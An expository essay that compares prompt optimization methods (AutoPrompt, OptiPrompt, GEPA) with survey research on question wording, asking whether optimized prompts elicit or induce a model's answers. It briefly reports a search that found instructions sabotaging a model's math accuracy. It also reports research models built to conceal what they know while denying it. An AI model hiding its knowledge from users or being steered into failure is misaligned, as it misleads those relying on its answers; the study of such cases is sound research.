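# Do optimized prompts reveal a model's latent beliefs or manufacture them?

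## What prompt search does and what a latent belief could be

A language model is a computer program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict which words fit where. People use one by giving it a piece of text, called a prompt, and reading what it produces. Two prompts that mean the same to a human reader can produce quite different answers. Prompt search is an automated procedure that tries many prompts and keeps those that score best on a chosen measure. The prompts it keeps are called optimized prompts, and they often produce far better answers than the prompts people write. Researchers disagree about what follows from that. The better answer may already have been in the model, or the search may have put it there. The difference matters to anyone who uses such answers to find out what a model knows, can do or values.

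Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) reported an early example in *AutoPrompt*. In one test, BERT, a small Google model that fills in blanks in sentences, had to name the genres of more than 900 musicians. Given the plain sentence "X plays Y music", with the musician's name for X and a blank for Y, BERT was correct 0.75 percent of the time. A search then found the wording "X freaking genre orchestra fiction acid Y", which raised the score to about 55 percent.

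The odd wording's correct answers are very poor evidence that BERT had stored any particular musician's genre. Zhong, Friedman and Chen (2021), in *Factual Probing Is [MASK]*, found that the wording produced the answer "jazz" more than 95 percent of the time, whoever the musician was. Jazz is correct for about 55 percent of the test, so someone who knew nothing about music could have done as well by writing "jazz" on every line. A related search of their own scored 55.3 percent on the same facts with a network whose weights were random numbers, and which had therefore learned nothing.

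### The search loop

Training sets a model's weights, the numbers (110 million in this version of BERT) that the program uses to turn an input into an output. Whatever the model has retained from its training text is stored in the weights. A prompt search changes only the input, unlike fine-tuning, which trains the model further and alters the weights. Even with the weights fixed, a new answer may not have come from them, because the search uses the correct answers to hundreds of similar questions, and the prompt it produces can carry some of that information to the model.

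In the musical genre search, for example, Shin and colleagues collected 1,000 pairs of musician and genre, none of which appeared in the test, and set aside a fifth as development data. The prompt began as a musician's name, five empty slots for words, and a blank for the genre. The program worked on one slot at a time. It used the gradient, which measures how the model's output changes as its input changes, to quickly estimate how much each word in the vocabulary would raise the probability of the correct answers. It then ran the model with each of the most promising words on a fresh batch of pairs, kept the word that scored best, and drew up new candidates from there. After every round it scored the current prompt on the development data, and at the end it returned the prompt with the best score. The researchers then tested this prompt on the held-out questions, which they had kept out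 of the search.

Testing a prompt on held-out questions shows whether it works only on the questions used to select it. Battle and Gollapudi (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Eccentric Automatic Prompts*, had small models rewrite their own prompts for school mathematics. With ten questions to search on, Mistral-7B found a prompt that let it solve 60 percent of those ten and 20 percent of ten new ones. With a hundred questions, the figures were 43 and 39 percent. Ten questions is a tiny sample, so luck accounts for some of the first drop, but one would expect accuracy to fall on new questions.

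Held-out questions do not catch a regularity that also appears in the questions used for the search. Jazz, for example, was the most common genre in both sets. Shin and colleagues anticipated a crude form of this problem and excluded proper nouns and every correct answer in the training data from the prompt's slots. The search still produced a prompt that led to "jazz". "Acid jazz" is the name of a genre, which may explain why "acid" is one of the prompt's five words, though Zhong and colleagues say that how such prompts work is often obscure.

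### Three kinds of search

*Bi-Level Prompt Optimization for Multimodal LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) divides prompt searches mainly into those over text and those over continuous vectors, and includes searches in which a language model writes the prompts in the first group. Those searches are worth treating separately here because they have different requirements and produce a different kind of evidence.

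**Search over words.** The musical genre case belongs here. The score need not be the number of correct answers, however. Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025), in *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, looked for strings of words that make a model behave as it does under some given plain prompt. They let the model continue the plain prompt p* many times, which gave a set of continuations d₁ to dₙ, and then searched for a prompt p that minimized the average of

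log P(dᵢ | p*) − log P(dᵢ | p).

The lower this quantity, the more similar the effects of the two prompts. For "Construct a web address for a book recommendation website", the search found a string that begins "onas books auored A gateway URL". The found prompts relied on words that are rarer in the training text. Although the outputs were similar, a simple classifier could also distinguish the found prompts from plain ones with high accuracy using the model's internal activity. Two prompts can evidently produce similar outputs through different internal processing, so similar output alone is weak evidence that an odd prompt works the way a plain one does.

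**Search over continuous input vectors.** A model first converts each word into a vector, a list of numbers (768 of them in BERT). OptiPrompt, the method of Zhong and colleagues, adjusts these numbers directly, in small steps that raise the probability of the correct answers in the training examples. The resulting vectors need not match any word in the vocabulary, and *Modular Prompt Optimization* (2026) notes that they do not correspond to human-readable instructions. Five free vectors contain 3,840 adjustable numbers, which can hold much more information from the training examples than five words can.

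The extra room also seems to help find what is in the weights. Zhong and colleagues separated out 396 "hard" genre facts, which their baseline models had failed to predict from the training examples. The plain sentence and the optimized words each got 0.3 percent of these right, while OptiPrompt got 24 percent. So BERT probably held some information about musical genre that both wordings missed, though Zhong and colleagues caution that they cannot rule out subtler patterns in the training examples as an explanation.

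In some prompt searches, a language model writes the prompts. A current example is the optimizer GEPA (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025). It starts with a pool of one plain prompt. In each round it picks a prompt from the pool, runs the system on three training questions, and records the inputs, reasoning, outputs, score and any written feedback, such as a list of documents the system missed. A language model reads this record, diagnoses what went wrong and writes a new version of the prompt. If the new version beats the old one on the same three questions, it joins the pool and is scored on a separate validation set. GEPA picks its next starting point from the prompts that do best on at least one validation question, because always refining the prompt with the best overall score tends to get the search stuck.

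Agrawal and colleagues applied GEPA to HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require information from several Wikipedia articles. The seed prompt for one step of the system was one line telling the model to produce a search query from the question and a summary. The optimized prompt is a page of advice, which includes looking for what the first search missed, not paraphrasing the question, and searching for the wider region if the summary covers only a small parish. With OpenAI's GPT-4.1 Mini, accuracy on 300 held-out questions rose from 38 to 69 percent.

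| Kind of search | What supplies the score | Access to the weights | Second model | Readable result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Over words, guided by gradients | Labelled answers, or a model's own output under another prompt | Yes | No | Seldom |
| Over continuous vectors | Labelled answers | Yes | No | No |
| Prompts written by a language model | Labelled answers or another metric, with written feedback if there is any | No | Yes, or another copy of the same one | Usually |

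Some searches over words don't use gradients, so they work on models whose weights aren't public. All three kinds of prompt search need a score.

### What a search may be looking for

A search may target a fact, an ability, an opinion or a value. A claim about a fact, such as a musician's genre, can be checked against the world. An ability, such as school mathematics, can be tested by success on the task, since it is hard to succeed on many new problems without the ability. A low score is much less informative, because a prompt can make a model fail at something it can do. Agrawal and colleagues inverted GEPA's score to reward failure, and searched for instructions that would worsen GPT-5 Mini's performance on a mathematics contest. The winning instruction added remarks about honey, the Nile and the sleep of dolphins, and the share of correct answers fell from 76 to 10 percent. Most replies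 ended with the literal placeholder for the answer instead of a number.

Opinions and values have no such answer key. An opinion is a position on a particular question, such as whether a tax is too high. A stated value is a preference or moral position that a model expresses when asked, regardless of how it behaves elsewhere. Someone who searches for a model's opinion has to choose which answer the search will reward, and could choose "yes" as easily as "no". If both searches succeed, their success doesn't show what the model thought beforehand. Deciding between the two answers requires some other measure, which needs its own justification.

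### Two meanings of belief

Whether an optimized prompt reveals a belief depends on what "belief" means for a language model. The word has two working meanings here, and neither requires a view on whether models have minds. A belief can be information that guides many of a model's outputs, including outputs on other subjects. It can also be a disposition to assert something when the subject comes up.

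People mostly assert the same beliefs that guide their behavior, but a model can have a belief in one of these senses and completely lack it in the other. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models that researchers deliberately built this way. One of them gives replies that fit a female user but denies knowing her gender when she asks directly. It has the belief as information that guides its replies, but not as something it asserts. The most effective way to elicit the secret was to write the opening words of the model's reply and let the model finish the sentence. BERT under the odd genre prompt is the opposite case, because it is disposed to assert "jazz" of nearly every musician and the assertion reflects no information about the musician.

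Whether a prompt reveals a belief is therefore at least two questions. The first is whether the model is disposed to assert something under that prompt, which is close to trivial once an optimized prompt has made the model say it. The second, which is nearly always the interesting one, is whether the model has information to that effect that guides its behavior.

### Eliciting and inducing

Latent knowledge is information held in a model's weights that does not appear in its ordinary answers. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David et al., 2026) offers a way to measure something close to it. In the paper's example, a model may correctly name the Boardwalk as the club where Oasis played their first gig, but fail to name Oasis when asked which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk. The paper defines a model as *encoding* a fact if it gets the fact right more than half the time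 in at least one of two tasks that supply the original Wikipedia passage up to the missing name. The model *knows* the fact if it passes the same threshold on each of four questions, which vary the phrasing and the direction. Latent knowledge is roughly what a model encodes but does not know. It is common in the models tested. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95 to 98 percent of the facts but could not recall 25 to 33 percent without reasoning first.

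The encoding test is itself a very helpful prompt, with a median of 100 words of context. A correct answer shows that the model has stored the fact only if the passage does not give the answer away, so Calderon and colleagues chose facts that a reader could not guess from the text and turned off the models' reasoning for this part of the test.

A prompt *elicits* an answer or ability when it brings out something the model's weights already held. It *induces* an answer when the content came from the prompt itself or from the search that chose it. The Wikipedia passage elicits the name of the band, if the selection worked. The odd genre prompt induces "jazz".

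The same prompt can elicit what a model already has and induce something new. GEPA instructs the model that rewrites the prompts to collect "niche and domain specific factual information" from the training questions and include it, since the system may not have it later. The optimized HotpotQA prompt mixes general advice with worked examples, including one about the population of the Madeira archipelago. The advice presumably elicits a skill at writing search queries that GPT-4.1 Mini already had. But when an answer contains a fact that the rewriting model copied into the prompt, that fact was induced. The 31-point gain does not show how much came from eliciting and how much from inducing.

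The literature contains three competing views of optimized prompts. The first is that they uncover what the model already held. Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2019) write in *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* that any single prompt therefore gives only a lower bound on a model's knowledge. The second is that the search supplies the answer. Youssef, Koraş and colleagues (2023) still considered this an open possibility after surveying the field in *Give Me the Facts!* The third is that the model often had no settled answer, and that every wording, plain or odd, helps to produce the answer it gets.

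## What survey research found about wording and answers

Survey researchers have faced much the same problem with people since at least 1941, because an interviewer who gets an answer may have found an opinion or helped to create one. Most of their experiments use a split ballot, in which interviewers put one version of a question to a random half of the sample and another version to the rest. A large difference between the halves almost certainly comes from the change in the question. Kalton and Schuman (1982) point out in *The Effect of the Question on Survey Responses* that a split ballot can show that two versions of an opinion question give different results, but usually not which version is better, because there are no correct answers to check the responses against.

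### Order and wording

In 1948, interviewers asked a sample of Americans whether the United States should admit Communist news reporters, and 37 percent said it should. They asked other respondents the same question, but only after asking whether a Communist country like Russia should admit American reporters. Most said Russia should, and 73 percent then said the United States should admit Communist reporters.

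*Generalization of Classic Question Order Effects Across Cultures* (Stark, Silber and colleagues, 2018) attributes the jump to a norm of evenhandedness. Someone who has just claimed a right for American reporters feels that fairness requires the same right for the other side. This happens only if respondents accept the norm, normally prefer one side to the other, and had not already thought of the norm when they heard the first question. If that is correct, the first question reminded people of their existing belief in fairness rather than creating it.

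Later surveys give this some support. In *Conditional Order Effects*, Smith (1982) separated respondents to the same two questions by whether they would let the Russian reporters in. Among people who would keep them out, being asked about the Russians first lowered support for American reporters in the Soviet Union by about 18 points. Nearly everyone who would let them in supported the American reporters in either order. The 18-point figure is rough because there were only 114 opponents in all, and question order also affected who became an opponent. Still, the effect of the earlier question seems to have depended on the respondent's own reaction to it.

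Smith also describes a "propaganda effect", in which the earlier question supplies the information that people then use. His example is a survey that asks whether people know that drunk drivers kill 50,000 Americans a year, and then asks about tougher penalties. In the terms used for prompts, the drunk-driving question induces a consideration, while the reporter question elicits one. Smith concedes that it is hard in practice to tell whether a question has created something new or drawn on existing attitudes.

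These effects vary with time and place. The reporter effect was considerably smaller in 1980 than in 1948. Stark and colleagues repeated a similar 1947 experiment on whether labor unions and businesses should be free to give money to political campaigns. In 1947, support for union contributions was 23 percent when the union question came first and 16 percent when it followed the business question. In a new American sample, collected between 2013 and 2015, the figures were 43 and 38 percent.

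A single word can also change people's answers. Schuman and Presser found in 1981 that more Americans would allow a speech against religion if the question included the word "freedom". A later study of 23,370 people found the same effect in the United States and in four of ten other countries, according to the University of Mannheim's *New publication*. The researchers attribute the difference between countries to cultural values, which makes sense if the word reminds people of something they care about.

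Wording can also change an answer without changing what comes to mind. In 1941 Donald Rugg compared two questions (quoted in Macmillan's *It Depends How You Ask*). One asked whether the United States should allow public speeches against democracy, and the other whether it should forbid them. Far more people said "no" to allowing the speeches than said "yes" to forbidding them, although the two answers amount to the same policy. Holleman (1999), in *The Nature of the Forbid/Allow Asymmetry*, found in two experiments that both verbs measure the same attitude, which is evidence against the explanation that "forbid" makes people think about civil liberties. Refusing to forbid something is a weaker commitment than allowing it, and her later paper, *The Meanings of 'Yes' and 'No'* (2006), locates the difference in the last step, where people translate a similar attitude into one of the available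 answers.

The answer options also affect what people say. Kalton and Schuman describe an experiment in which 59.6 percent of respondents agreed that individuals are more to blame than social conditions for crime. When other respondents heard the statement with the two causes swapped, only 43.2 percent disagreed. The two figures should match if people respond only to the content, but some people tend to agree with whatever the interviewer reads out. In another experiment, people were given a list of five things to want in a job, and 59 percent picked important work that gives a feeling of accomplishment. When people answered in their own words, 21 percent said something comparable, and nearly 60 percent of the answers did not fit any item on the list. Krosnick (1999), in *Survey Research*, adds that people generally choose from the list even when the best answer isn't on it.

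### Answers without opinions

Around 1980 George Bishop, a political scientist at the University of Cincinnati, asked people whether the government should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which he had invented for the survey. About a third of them gave an opinion, according to *Vanity Fair*, a news item from the university.

People also give opinions on real but obscure laws. Schuman and Presser asked about two proposed laws that hardly anyone could have heard of, and 30 percent of respondents expressed a view. When the interviewer offered "no opinion" as a choice, 10 percent or fewer did, a drop of at least two thirds. Researchers call an answer from someone who had no opinion on the matter a non-attitude. Such answers are not necessarily random, since some people presumably guessed what the law was about from its name and answered from their general views on government.

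People also change their answers on issues they have certainly heard of. Zaller and Feldman (1992), in *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, give two typical examples from the National Election Studies, an academic survey of American voters. In January 1980, interviewers asked roughly 830 people whether the United States should try hard to get along with Russia, and whether the government should cut services to reduce spending. They asked the same people again in June. With answers sorted into two sides, a middle position and "unsure", only 45 to 55 percent gave the same answer both times. About 30 percent would have done so by chance. On Russia, roughly one person in eight switched sides.

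Surveys that interview the same people three or five times suggest that nearly all of this movement in answers is random, though some of these people may really have changed their minds in six months.

### Questions of fact

The way a question is asked can also change people's answers about facts they know well. Kalton and Schuman report a telephone experiment by Locander and Burton on family income. One version asked whether the family earned more than $5,000, then more than $7,500, and so on up to $25,000, and stopped at the first "no". Another version started at $25,000 and went down until the first "yes". An income of $15,000 or more was reported by 37.5 percent of respondents with the rising version and 63.7 percent with the falling version, so at least one of these figures must be badly wrong. People in a hurry may have given whichever answer ended the series early, which would mean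 a low income in the rising version and a high income in the falling one, but this is only a guess.

Changing the format of a question can get people to report facts they would otherwise withhold. In the randomized response technique, a random device picks which of two questions the respondent answers, and the interviewer doesn't know which. Locander and colleagues tested the technique on matters they could check, including charges of drunken driving. Underreporting was 35 percent with the technique and averaged 48 percent with other methods. The respondents presumably knew whether the police had charged them, so the technique elicited answers they already had.

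In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction* (1974), Elizabeth Loftus and John Palmer found that the wording of a question can lead people to later report something they did not see. They showed 150 students a film of a car crash, then asked 50 of them how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into" each other and another 50 how fast they were going when they "hit" each other. They did not ask the remaining 50 about speed. A week later, the researchers asked all the students whether they had seen broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said they had seen some, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the group not asked about speed.

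Everyone was asked the same later question, so the difference must come from a lasting effect of the word "smashed" in the question a week earlier. The word may have created a false memory of glass, or a memory of a violent crash from which some students inferred that there must have been glass. In both cases the original question induced the answer, but the verb changed the answers of only about one student in five.

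In *Money, Time, and Political Knowledge* (2008), Markus Prior and Arthur Lupia tested whether ordinary surveys miss things that people know by asking more than 1,200 Americans questions about politics. Some had a minute for each question and others had a day, and some in each group earned a dollar for every correct answer. Compared with having a minute and no pay, pay alone raised the number of correct answers by 11 percent, extra time alone by 18 percent, and both together by 24 percent.

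The effect of pay alone is better evidence of what people already knew. A dollar gives them no information about politics, and a minute leaves little time to look anything up, so the extra correct answers probably came from trying harder to remember. People given a day could find the answers elsewhere, so the gain from extra time reflects both memory and the ability to learn, and the total gain does not show how much came from each. A gain in a model's score from an optimized prompt can be ambiguous in the same way.

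### Three explanations

Philip Converse argued in 1964 that answers are unstable mainly because many people have no meaningful view on the issue and pick an option almost at random to avoid disappointing the interviewer. People who gave opinions on Bishop's invented act were doing something like this.

Christopher Achen, Robert Erikson and others replied in the 1970s that unstable answers are poor evidence that people lack opinions. A person whose attitude never changes will still answer a vague question inconsistently, just as a person of constant weight will get different readings from a bad scale. They attributed the variation to measurement error, and after they corrected for it statistically, people's true attitudes appeared very stable. In *Frame of Reference and the Survey Response*, an early version of their theory, Zaller and Feldman (1987) write that Converse attributed the instability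 to vague minds and Achen to vague questions.

Each side has a fair objection to the other. Converse's original model treats anyone who wavers as having no attitude, which is too strict if questions are hard to interpret. He later accepted that attitudes can be more or less "crystallized", but nobody found a way to measure crystallization apart from the stability it was supposed to explain. Achen's model assumes that every respondent has a true attitude, but it is hard to see what the true attitude to an imaginary law would be. Error typically makes up half or more of the variation in answers in his model, which does not explain where that error comes from.

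Zaller and Feldman proposed that most people have neither a fixed opinion nor an empty mind. They have a mixture of considerations, meaning reasons for favoring one side of an issue that may or may not come to mind when someone asks. The thought that the Pentagon wastes money is a consideration in a question about defense spending. The theory has three axioms:

1. **Ambivalence.** Most people hold opposing considerations on most issues.
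2. **Response.** People answer by averaging across the considerations that are salient at that moment.
3. **Accessibility.** Which considerations become salient is partly random, and those that a person has thought about recently are somewhat more likely to do so.

An earlier question or a loaded word makes some considerations easier to recall, which changes the average. The theory explains why people contradict themselves when the wording stays the same and why a change of wording can push many people in the same direction. Random measurement error does not explain that shared shift.

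To test the theory, Zaller and Feldman used a 1987 survey in which interviewers spoke to 457 people in May and 360 in June. Half answered each policy question and then described what had gone through their minds. The other half first talked about the ideas in the question and then answered it. In the second group, about three quarters showed some conflict on each issue. One teacher wanted more government spending in May because of a crisis in education. In June the same teacher wanted cuts because the government was too big, and did not mention schools.

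People with more consistent considerations also gave more stable answers. Among those who explained themselves after answering, people whose remarks all favored one side gave the same answer in both interviews 87 to 96 percent of the time, depending on the issue. People whose remarks were evenly divided did so 50 to 59 percent of the time, though each issue had only 7 to 11 such people. Conflict within a single interview barely predicted whether a person would change sides. Evidently, people who contradict themselves between interviews are often unaware of any conflict while answering.

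Making people think before answering did not make their answers more stable, and less politically aware people became less consistent. This contradicts a prediction of the theory that answers vary because people consult only a few of their considerations. The comparison is imperfect because only one of the two groups had an explicit option to say that they had no interest in the issue. But in experiments by Timothy Wilson and colleagues, asking people for their reasons also made their stated attitudes less reliable. Wilson's explanation is that people then overweight the reasons they can put into words and neglect their feelings. Asking people to think harder can therefore bring more considerations to mind and still produce a less representative answer.

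Supporters of Achen have a good reply to the sampling theory. If 80 percent of a person's considerations are liberal and one of them decides each answer, that person will give the liberal answer in 80 percent of many interviews. This average is stable, so it could be called the person's true attitude. Zaller and Feldman agree that most opinions have a central tendency, so this disagreement is partly about words. The theories differ more clearly over whose answers should change when the questionnaire changes. Sampling implies that it will mostly be people with mixed views, and Roger Tourangeau and colleagues found roughly this in 1989. Earlier questions moved answers by an average of 19 points among people who had mixed feelings about an issue they considered important, and did not move other people's answers.

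A supporter of Converse could object that people who will give an opinion on an imaginary law will also give reasons for it if asked. In their 1987 paper, Zaller and Feldman considered whether their respondents were "just talking at random". They thought not, because the remarks were varied and obviously relevant, but they could not easily measure how much respondents cared about the concerns they raised.

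*How We Do Things with Surveys* (2025) criticizes theories of this kind for assuming that respondents simply report what is in their minds. People also use their answers to show loyalty to a party or to annoy a pollster. Someone who falsely reports having voted may be trying to communicate that they are a responsible citizen. Answers may also be subject to a demand effect, in which the respondent's guess about what the questioner wants changes the answer. Researchers can put bounds on the size of this effect. These findings don't refute the sampling theory, but they mean that an answer can differ from every consideration the person had in mind.

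### A worked example

Suppose a person holds six considerations for a proposal and four against it. When an interviewer asks about the proposal, three of the ten come to mind at random, and the person follows the majority. There are 120 ways to choose three considerations from ten, and 80 of them include at least two in favor. The person therefore says "yes" 67 percent of the time. The chance that two separate interviews produce the same answer is

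(2/3)² + (1/3)² = 5/9, or 56 percent.

Two coin tosses would match 50 percent of the time. A researcher who interviewed this person twice could hardly tell them apart from someone with no opinion, even though this person's considerations never change.

Now suppose the wording always brings one of the four opposing considerations to mind. The other two come at random from the remaining nine, and the person says "yes" only if both are in favor. This happens in 15 of 36 cases, so the chance of a "yes" falls to 42 percent. In a poll of people like this, a two-to-one majority for the proposal would become a minority, although nothing stored in anyone's memory had changed.

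The same method gives the results of other wordings:

| What comes to mind | "Yes" answers |
|---|---|
| Three of the ten considerations at random | 67% |
| One stored consideration in favor, plus two others at random | 83% |
| One stored consideration against, plus two others at random | 42% |
| One new consideration against, supplied by the question, plus two of the ten at random | 33% |
| Two stored considerations against, plus one other at random | 0% |
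| All ten considerations | 100% |

Reminding people of an old objection gives 42 percent, and presenting a completely new one gives 33 percent. In a real survey, nobody knows which considerations people already had, so the size of a shift is poor evidence of whether a question elicited an existing consideration or induced a new one.

The example is too simple, at least in giving every consideration equal weight. In the example, a person with four considerations in favor and six against says "yes" 33 percent of the time, and a reminder of one in favor raises this to 58 percent. In the reporter experiment, the share saying "yes" rose from a similar level, 37 percent, to 73 percent. Perhaps fairness counted for more than an ordinary consideration, or some people treated it as a rule that settled the matter.

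Someone with nine considerations in favor and one against would say "yes" every time, even if the wording always brought up the one against. Ordinary wording changes should have little effect on such people.

### Where models differ

A pollster cannot observe the 67 percent in the example, because people remember earlier interviews and would soon object to hearing the same question again. Waiting a few months makes repetition easier but gives people time to change their minds, and two interviews are not enough to distinguish a real change from random variation. A language model with fixed weights retains nothing between separate runs unless someone includes it in the input, so researchers can ask it the same survey question thousands of times and measure how often it gives each answer. This removes a major obstacle in the dispute between Converse and Achen, but it does not settle which wording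 to use, because the imaginary person above would have a different exact percentage for each wording.

Survey experiments usually compare a few versions of a question in ordinary language. No pollster has tried thousands of versions on one respondent and kept the one that changed the answer most. A prompt search does this to a model, and it can use strings of words that no interviewer would read out. The person with nine considerations in favor has only one against and would need two in mind to say "no", so the wording would have to supply another. Ordinary survey questions seldom do that, so a person who gives the same answer under several wordings probably held that view beforehand. A model might also answer consistently under ordinary wordings and then reverse its answer under an optimized prompt. The human experiments set no upper limit on how large such a reversal could be, and the reversal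 alone would not show that the earlier answer had been unsettled.

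## The case that optimized prompts uncover stored knowledge

A prompt search does not change the model's weights. If the model correctly answers a held-out question with the optimized prompt after missing it with an earlier one, this seems to show that the answer was already in the weights and that the earlier prompt failed to elicit it.

The argument is strongest when the answers differ. A search on birthplaces produces one prompt, and researchers insert hundreds of names into it. If BERT answers "Florence" for Dante and "London" for John Donne, the difference must come from the names and what the weights do with them, because the rest of the prompt is the same. The argument doesn't apply to the musical genre prompt, which produced "jazz" for nearly everyone.

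A wrong answer, on the other hand, shows very little. Jiang and colleagues point out that a model may have learned Barack Obama's birthplace from a sentence like "The birth place of Barack Obama is Honolulu, Hawaii", and the prompt "Barack Obama was born in" may be a poor match for it. If every correct answer comes from the weights, then

number of facts stored ≥ number correct under the best prompt found so far.

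A better prompt can only raise this lower bound. The model also gets different facts right under different prompts, so counting every fact it gets right under at least one prompt could raise the bound further. But the bound is meaningful only if the prompts are chosen without using the answers to the test questions. Most models will repeat a word when told to, so without this restriction, every question has some prompt that yields the right answer.

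### Factual probing on BERT, 2019 to 2021

Fabio Petroni and colleagues introduced the standard test, LAMA, in *Language Models as Knowledge Bases?* (2019). LAMA takes facts such as "Dante, place of birth, Florence", turns each into a sentence with a blank, and checks how highly the model ranks the correct word among all the words in a fixed vocabulary. Later researchers mostly used a part of LAMA that covers 41 relations, such as place of birth or employer, with up to 1,000 facts for each and 34,039 in total. Each relation has one human-written sentence. An answer counts as correct only if the model ranks the right word first, and BERT scored 31.1 percent by that measure.

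Jiang and colleagues then built LPAQA, a collection of alternative prompts. They mined Wikipedia for sentences that mention both halves of a known fact and kept the words that connect them. They also translated existing prompts into German and back, which produced paraphrases such as "x has a common border with y" for "x shares a border with y". For each relation, they chose the prompt that scored best on a separate set of facts. These single prompts raised BERT's score to 34.1 percent, and a weighted combination of many prompts raised it to 39.6 percent.

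In one of their examples, given the prompt "DirectX is developed by", BERT assigned a probability of about 35 percent to Intel and 11 percent to Microsoft, the correct answer. Given "DirectX is created by", it assigned 10 percent to Intel and still 11 percent to Microsoft. BERT got the fact right with the second wording only because Intel became less likely. It associated Microsoft with DirectX under both wordings, as the uncovering view would predict, but the association was weak and the new wording did not strengthen it.

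AutoPrompt, the search by Shin and colleagues that produced the odd genre prompt, could use any sequence of words, grammatical or not. They reported 43.3 percent in 2020, and Zhong and colleagues got 42.2 percent when they rescored the published prompts. In 2021 Zhong and colleagues reached 48.6 percent with OptiPrompt, which searches over continuous vectors. Its best version starts from the vectors of the human-written sentence and minimizes the average −log P(correct answer) over 800 training facts for each relation.

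The table gives the percentage of facts BERT got right in Zhong and colleagues' tests. The fifth column leaves out facts that are easy to guess from a name, and the last covers only capital cities.

| Prompt | Year | What the search could choose | All facts | Without helpful names | Capitals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (always the most common answer) | – | – | 22.0 | 23.8 | 1.8 |
| LAMA, human-written | 2019 | Nothing | 31.1 | 21.8 | 68.0 |
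| LPAQA, best single prompt | 2019 | One of about 40 ordinary phrasings | 34.1 | 28.7 | 65.0 |
| AutoPrompt | 2020 | Any five tokens | 42.2 | 31.3 | 58.0 |
| OptiPrompt | 2021 | Any values for the prompt's vectors | 48.6 | 38.4 | 59.6 |

The gain is nearly as large without the helpful names, which supports the view that optimized prompts uncover stored knowledge. The results for capitals are harder to interpret. Guessing a common answer doesn't help there, because each country has its own capital, so the human-written prompt's 68 percent is very good evidence that BERT had stored these facts. But every search lowered the score. Zhong and colleagues suspect that few prompts work well for capitals and that the searches have trouble finding them. If so, even an optimized prompt gives only a lower bound on what BERT has stored, and AutoPrompt missed facts that a plain sentence retrieves. A skeptic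 would reply that the searches helped only where there were common answers to learn.

### How much information a prompt can hold

BERT's vocabulary has about 29,000 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Choosing one token freely conveys log₂ 29,000, or 14.8, bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. Five tokens allow about 2 × 10²² prompts, which is 74 bits.

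AutoPrompt's five tokens can't hold enough information to encode a long list of answers. Jiang and colleagues report that the answers within a relation have an average entropy of 3.6 bits, which is the average amount of information needed to specify an answer when one already knows how common each answer is. A list of a thousand answers would therefore take at least 3,600 bits. The five tokens hold 74 bits, enough for about twenty answers.

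Five tokens could still contain a rule that happens to work for many questions, such as "say jazz", because naming a single token takes only 15 bits. The capacity argument is therefore much more convincing when the score gives popular answers little credit. Jiang and colleagues also used such a score, computing accuracy separately for each distinct answer and then averaging the results. Always giving the most common answer scores 2.2 percent on this measure, compared with 22.0 percent on ordinary accuracy.

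A prompt can also look good by luck. Suppose that coin tosses determine the answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and that a model which knows nothing gives a random set of answers under each prompt. Someone who could try all 2⁷⁴ prompts would find one that gets a share q of the answers right, where

1 + q log₂ q + (1 − q) log₂(1 − q) = 74/1000.

This gives a q of about 66 percent. On another 1,000 coin tosses, the same prompt would be right about half the time. So even 74 bits can noticeably improve the score on the questions used in the search, though not on held-out ones.

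Some searches can put much less information into a prompt. Picking one prompt from a fixed list of N conveys at most log₂ N bits. LPAQA paraphrased human-written prompts by translation, without looking at any facts, and then picked one of about 40 candidates, which conveys at most about five bits per relation.

The argument is perhaps strongest for abilities. Shin and colleagues searched for prompts that make a model judge whether a film review is favorable. On reviews not used in the search, BERT's accuracy rose from 63.2 percent with a human-written prompt to 82.3 percent. RoBERTa, a similar but larger model, rose from 85.2 to 91.4 percent. These searches chose at most six tokens for the prompt and ten for the possible answers, a few hundred bits in all. It is hard to believe that so little information could teach a model to understand English film reviews, so the models must have had most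 of this ability already.

The bound is useless for continuous vectors. Five of BERT's input vectors contain 3,840 numbers, which at the usual 32 bits each could hold about 123,000 bits, enough to list a thousand answers more than thirty times over. An optimized prompt surely uses only a small part of this capacity, but the calculation can't show that the answers came from the weights rather than the prompt.

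It also fails for long prompts that another model writes. By the same calculation, a page of 500 tokens could hold more than 7,000 bits. Ordinary English holds less because it is more predictable than a random string, but a page still has room for dozens of facts. AutoPrompt can draw only on its training examples and the model under test, whereas a second model can add facts that appear in neither. The model under test may then answer a held-out question with information that the second model happened to put in the prompt. If the second model is a copy of the one under test, those facts at least come from the same weights.

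### Prompts shorter than their output

Schwarzschild, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking LLM Memorization through the Lens of Adversarial Compression*, use a similar idea to test whether a model has memorized a text. Their adversarial compression ratio is

length of the text ÷ length of the shortest prompt that makes the model produce it exactly,

with both lengths in tokens. If four tokens are enough to produce a twenty-token quotation, the ratio is 5. They count a text as memorized if the ratio is above 1, since a prompt shorter than the text presumably can't contain all of it. To estimate the ratio, an automated search looks for a prompt that works and then tries shorter ones. The search can miss the shortest prompt, so the true ratio may be higher than the estimate.

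The experiments used Pythia-1.4B, an open model whose training text is public. For famous quotations, the average ratio was 1.17, and 47 percent of the quotations counted as memorized. When ChatGPT paraphrased the quotations, the average fell to 0.68 and the share to 11 percent. The measure evidently detects stored wording more than stored ideas. The experiments also included random strings of tokens and sentences from Associated Press articles published in November 2023, after the model's training. None of these had a ratio above 1.

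The search could also make the model produce text it had never seen, but only with prompts at least as long as the text. A very short prompt that produces a text is therefore fairly good evidence that the model had stored it, though the output alone is no evidence.

Tokens are a poor unit for this comparison, because a token in an optimized prompt can convey much more than a token of English. Pythia's vocabulary has about 50,000 tokens, so each free choice conveys up to 15.6 bits. English is predictable, and a good language model might need only 4 bits per token to encode an ordinary sentence. Suppose a ten-token prompt produces a twenty-token sentence:

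- In tokens, the ratio is 20/10 = 2, and the sentence counts as memorized.
- In bits, the ratio is 80/156, or about 0.5, and the prompt has enough room to specify the whole sentence.

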